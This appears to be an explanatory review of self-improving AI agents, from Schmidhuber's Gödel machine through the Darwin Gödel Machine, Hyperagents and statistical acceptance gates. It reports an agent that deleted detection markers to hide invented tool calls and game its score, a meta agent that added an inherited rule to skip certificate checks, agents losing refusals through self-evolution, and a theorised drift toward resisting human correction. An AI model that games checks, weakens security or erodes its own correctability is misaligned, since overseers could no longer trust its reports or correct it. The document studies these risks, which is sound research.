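An agent that tests its successors can approve many that it could never prove to be good, but it learns only how they perform on the tasks it tried, within the time it allowed. The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The systems now named after it keep or discard rewrites based on their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

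### How the Gödel machine searches for proofs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer with a single, limited lifetime that tries to maximise its expected reward over the time it has left. Its initial software has two parts that run in parallel. The problem solver, which may be mediocre, interacts with the outside world. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the whole program, including its own code.

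The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the initial program. Putting a description of the program inside the program is no more circular than writing a quine. The search then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, each of which writes a proposed rewrite and a proof about it. A technique can add a line to the proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording part of the machine's observed state, so it cannot write an invalid proof.
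2. A technique can ask the machine to check whether its latest line is a target theorem, which states that switching to the rewrite at a given time has higher expected utility than carrying on with the search.
3. If the line is a target theorem and the time has not yet passed, the machine waits for that moment and runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software.

The searcher assigns each technique a probability and divides its time accordingly. In phase i, every technique with a probability of at least 2^−i runs for a number of steps equal to 2^i times its probability. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Long techniques get very little time, because the probability shrinks with every instruction. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of 100 instructions has a probability of 10^−100, and the search may take about 10^100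 times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity, a standard that ignores constant factors of any size. The machine may later find a rewrite that reduces the factor, but it has to use the slow search to find it.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that switching to it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because the target theorem compares switching with continuing to search, and the value of continuing already includes whatever the searcher would find later. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, waiting would be worth more, and the target theorem would be false.

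The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written down formally and that the axioms are consistent. But the axioms, including those about the environment, must also be sound, since a false target theorem would make the machine switch to a worse program. Even then, the result does not imply that the new program is the best possible, or that the machine will ever rewrite itself.

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem covers all later rewrites, including any that might be destructive, because the value of switching includes everything the new program will do. An agent wants this guarantee for its descendants. But the guarantee also makes the target theorem hard to prove whenever the new program will act on proofs of its own, because the machine then faces the Löbian obstacle.

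If a quick change would double the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating its exact value. But the value of most changes depends on how the world responds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a programming agent built around a language model. A new tool for running tests might help the agent in one setup and confuse it in another, and nobody has axioms that could be used to prove which will happen.

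People often improve programs by trying out changes whose benefits they cannot prove. Schmidhuber is still untroubled by rewrites that have no proof, since he says humans "cannot do much either" in such cases. His better argument against relying on trials is that a machine could test only one policy for a whole life, because the test would take up that life. His earlier success-story algorithm nevertheless relied on measurement, and undid self-modifications that had not been followed by faster reward. Later systems based on the Gödel machine also rely on measurement, using short tests.

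### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and their co-authors drop the demand for proof and keep an archive of agents, as evolution keeps a population. The archive starts with one simple agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The language model itself never changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
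2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes one new feature for its own code.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A child can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, a bad change made later progress harder. When they held fixed the agent that writes the changes, progress soon levelled off.

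After 80 rounds, the success rate on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. On all of Polyglot, the same agent reached 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks used to select the agent, as expected when a search picks whatever scores highest.

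Much of the improvement was real, though. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never seen, and it also did far better than the original when the researchers gave it a different language model. These results are from 2025 language models.

In another experiment, the system did cheat. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result without using the tool. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the program add markers to its records whenever the model really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that looked for them.

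One agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 without cheating, using methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for, so the detector found nothing even though the model still invented results. Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more frequent when they did not hide the detection code from the agents.

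*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) goes on to describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. That measure is closer to what a parent agent needs to know, but the descendants must exist before anyone can test them.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable when the task is programming, but getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. The machine also uses a fixed procedure, written by people, to choose what to change.

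*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive. The parent's meta agent receives the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and may edit any of the code. The system then tests the new hyperagent on a few tasks, continues with the rest if it does well enough, and adds it to the archive. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system picked parents or scored the results.

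| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Polyglot, all tasks | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents (2026) | predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 0% | 71.0% |
| Hyperagents (2026) | designing rewards to train a robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

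The figures for Hyperagents are medians of five runs. The rise from 0 to 71 per cent exaggerates the progress, because the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An existing reviewing program scored 63 per cent on the same test.

The meta agents improved too. Without being told to, they added code to track performance across generations and a memory of what had worked and why. The researchers moved hyperagents trained on paper review and robotics to grading solutions to math olympiad problems, and stopped the meta agents from changing further. In 50 rounds, the transferred meta agents produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original meta agent's graders scored 0. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620 and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the part that writes successors.

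The agents had no access to the final test tasks, so they could not learn the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could still have gamed the scores used during training.

An agent can also learn unsafe behaviour from a benchmark and pass it on to its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents. Some of the benchmark's tasks involved websites with self-signed certificates, so no independent authority vouched for the sites' identity. The meta agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark, which didn't penalise the instruction enough to remove it.

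### A guarantee within limits

No gate can be both sound and complete when it judges what programs do with unlimited running time. Moser and colleagues also proved that this difficulty disappears once the agent limits its tests. Let a program's limited score be 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher considers at most B proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, runs each for at most T steps, and returns the first whose limited score is higher than the current agent's.

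This searcher always halts. Every program it returns is an improvement by the limited score, and it finds such an improvement if the B proposals include one and all of them arrive in time. The self-referring candidate that defeats an unlimited gate does not defeat this searcher, because it has to run the searcher before it can answer. The searcher runs programs for up to T steps each and so takes more than T steps in total, which means the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

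The same method works for an agent that interacts with an environment if there are finitely many actions and observations, the agent's computing time per step is limited, and the probabilities and rewards are known fractions. A benchmark run with a real language model meets these conditions at best approximately. The outputs vary from run to run, and the tasks are a sample of those that matter.

### How a rising score can hide a decline

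The guarantee covers a single update but not a series of them. Moser and colleagues construct programs whose limited score improves at every update while their true score, which ignores time, gets worse.

One example has ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and the right answer to each is 1. The original program p₀ solves all ten, but waits more than T steps before each answer. Each update makes the program answer one more task immediately and another incorrectly, so pᵢ answers the first i tasks immediately, gets the last i wrong, and solves the rest slowly.

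| Program | Solved within T steps | Solved slowly | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that makes no errors by the limited score accepts all five updates. No program in the series is deceptive or refers to itself. The gate scores both a slow right answer and a wrong answer as 0, so it cannot detect that one has replaced the other.

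A longer time limit reveals the decline because slow answers then count. With a limit of 3T steps, p₀ would score 10 and p₁ only 9, and the gate would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a short limit for routine tests and an occasional check with a longer one. If the agent makes that check only after five updates, it learns that it has lost half its ability, and it can recover only if it has kept a copy of p₀. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine would allow this, but an agent that overwrites itself could not recover.

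No fixed limit solves the problem for good, since a similar series with longer waits defeats a limit of 3T. It is an open question how fast the decline can go when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer checks.

Extra time also does not help with behaviour that the test never triggers, such as the answers a program's distant descendants give in the chocolate problem.

### Statistical rules for accepting updates

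A measured improvement may also be luck. If each useless candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, an agent that tries 288 of them will accept about 14. A candidate may learn to do tasks the current agent fails but get worse at tasks the current agent does well.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address both problems for agents that rewrite the code, instructions and tools around a fixed language model. Rewards for each task lie between 0 and 1, and the aim is to raise the average over all the tasks that users bring. Let Z be the estimated share of tasks that the current agent fails. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

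- Its estimated gain on failed tasks adds at least τ to the overall average.
- Its estimated average change on the other tasks, whether up or down, is at most δ.
- The following guaranteed gain is above zero, where each e is the margin of error of an estimate:

guaranteed gain = τ − e₁ − (1 − Z + e₂) × (δ + e₃).

The formula treats every change on the successful tasks as a loss. Suppose Z is 0.3, τ is 0.10, δ is 0.05 and all three margins are 0.01. The guaranteed gain is then 0.09 − 0.71 × 0.06, or about 0.047. If less test data widens the margins to 0.04, the guaranteed gain falls to about −0.007, and the agent has to reject the same candidate.

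Cai and colleagues prove that the rule has only a small, known probability of accepting a candidate whose true gain is below the guaranteed one. If these error probabilities sum to at most 5 per cent across all updates, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the final agent is better than the original by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains, even though each update depends on earlier ones. A designer could keep the total within 5 per cent by allowing an error probability of 2.5 per cent for the first update, 1.25 per cent for the next and so on, though each update would then need more test data. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors does not give a designer this control over the total error probability.

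The result depends on substantial assumptions. The rewards and the mix of tasks must stay the same, though one version of the theorem allows the mix to change by subtracting a penalty. The tests must sample the tasks that users bring, and the agent needs fresh reference data after every update, since a new agent fails at different tasks. The reward also has to measure what users want. Cai and colleagues' guarantee extends to users' real interests only if someone can limit how far the reward differs from those interests.

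The guarantee covers average performance, so it does little to rule out rare disasters. An agent relying on tests alone would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk at a rewrite is below Fallenstein's figure of one in 100 billion. Those trials would all have to be drawn from the situations that the successor will actually meet.

A cautious statistical gate rejects many good candidates, just as a gate that demands proofs does. Cai and colleagues generated 288 modifications of an agent that solves data-science problems. In later, more thorough tests, about a third appeared to meet the target for improvement, but the original validation had accepted only two. The later tests confirmed that one of the rejected candidates had a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on the tasks used. In the original validation, its estimated gain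 on failed tasks had also been well above the target, but the margin of error was too wide for it to be accepted.

Testing also takes more runs as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining improvements are smaller and harder to tell apart from losses. In the worst case, the number of runs that any reliable procedure needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's average reward and 1.

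### Measured loss of safety

The true score in Moser's example counts correct answers. In practice, an agent can also lose a property that its tests never measured. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for such losses in agents that learn from their own experience.

A coding agent using the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds, summarising its past attempts into strategies that it kept in its context as it worked. The model itself did not change. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before these rounds and 54.4 per cent afterwards. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

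Changing the model had similar effects. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing programming tasks and solving them, and all of them became less safe. In a run of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten steps, safety declined gradually, with no sudden drop that would have alerted a supervisor. An agent that had taught itself to operate a computer began to follow harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

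An agent can also learn the wrong lesson directly from experience. Researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent received a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of 2025 chose the action that had received good ratings even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. A medical agent whose record showed good ratings for reassurance advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers invented the records, the figure shows how easily a misleading record sways the models but not how often agents collect one.

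Pu and colleagues cite later studies that found related problems. In work from 2026, the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness measured by an outside standard fell. In other work, an agent's growing collection of skills made it worse at its tasks. Pu and colleagues also find that studies of systems that improve their own improvement procedure focus on ability and seldom check whether safety rules still hold across the same series of versions.

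Adding refusals to the tests that a successor must pass would have caught the fall from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. But once a search selects for the refusal score, the agent may find a way to raise it without becoming safer, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with the markers. Tests not used for selection are harder to game, though they become less independent each time someone uses their results to choose between successors.

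### Whether a successor can still learn

An update can improve an agent's present performance while damaging its ability to learn, a conflict known as the utility–learning tension. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give an exact condition for avoiding this conflict. They use a standard definition under which a task is learnable if some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough to find a nearly correct rule with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from.

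The number of examples an agent needs depends on its capacity, which is roughly the largest number of examples its possible models can fit whatever their labels. If the models can fit any labels on 1,000 examples, a perfect fit to 1,000 examples is no evidence about the next one. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learnability if and only if the capacity of all the models it could reach through its updates has a fixed limit. Without a limit, a series of updates that each look useful can make a learnable task unlearnable. They propose accepting an update only if it improves the score on separate validation data and keeps the capacity below a cap. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of data, so an agent that exceeds the cap may still learn the tasks it actually meets.

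*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies this to human correction. An agent with enough capacity can store each correction as an isolated exception and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. It can also rewrite its learning rule. Suppose an agent learns both from task rewards and from people's corrections, and each update slightly reduces the weight of the corrections. The agent keeps getting better at its tasks and passes the same behavioural tests as before, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less.

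Wang and colleagues suspect that agents will have an incentive to make their successors less responsive to correction, since corrections can get in the way of reward. Their case for this is mainly theoretical. They propose testing for it directly by giving each new version a batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes, including in situations the corrections did not mention. The test has to come before the update takes effect, because correction cannot repair a successor that no longer responds to it.
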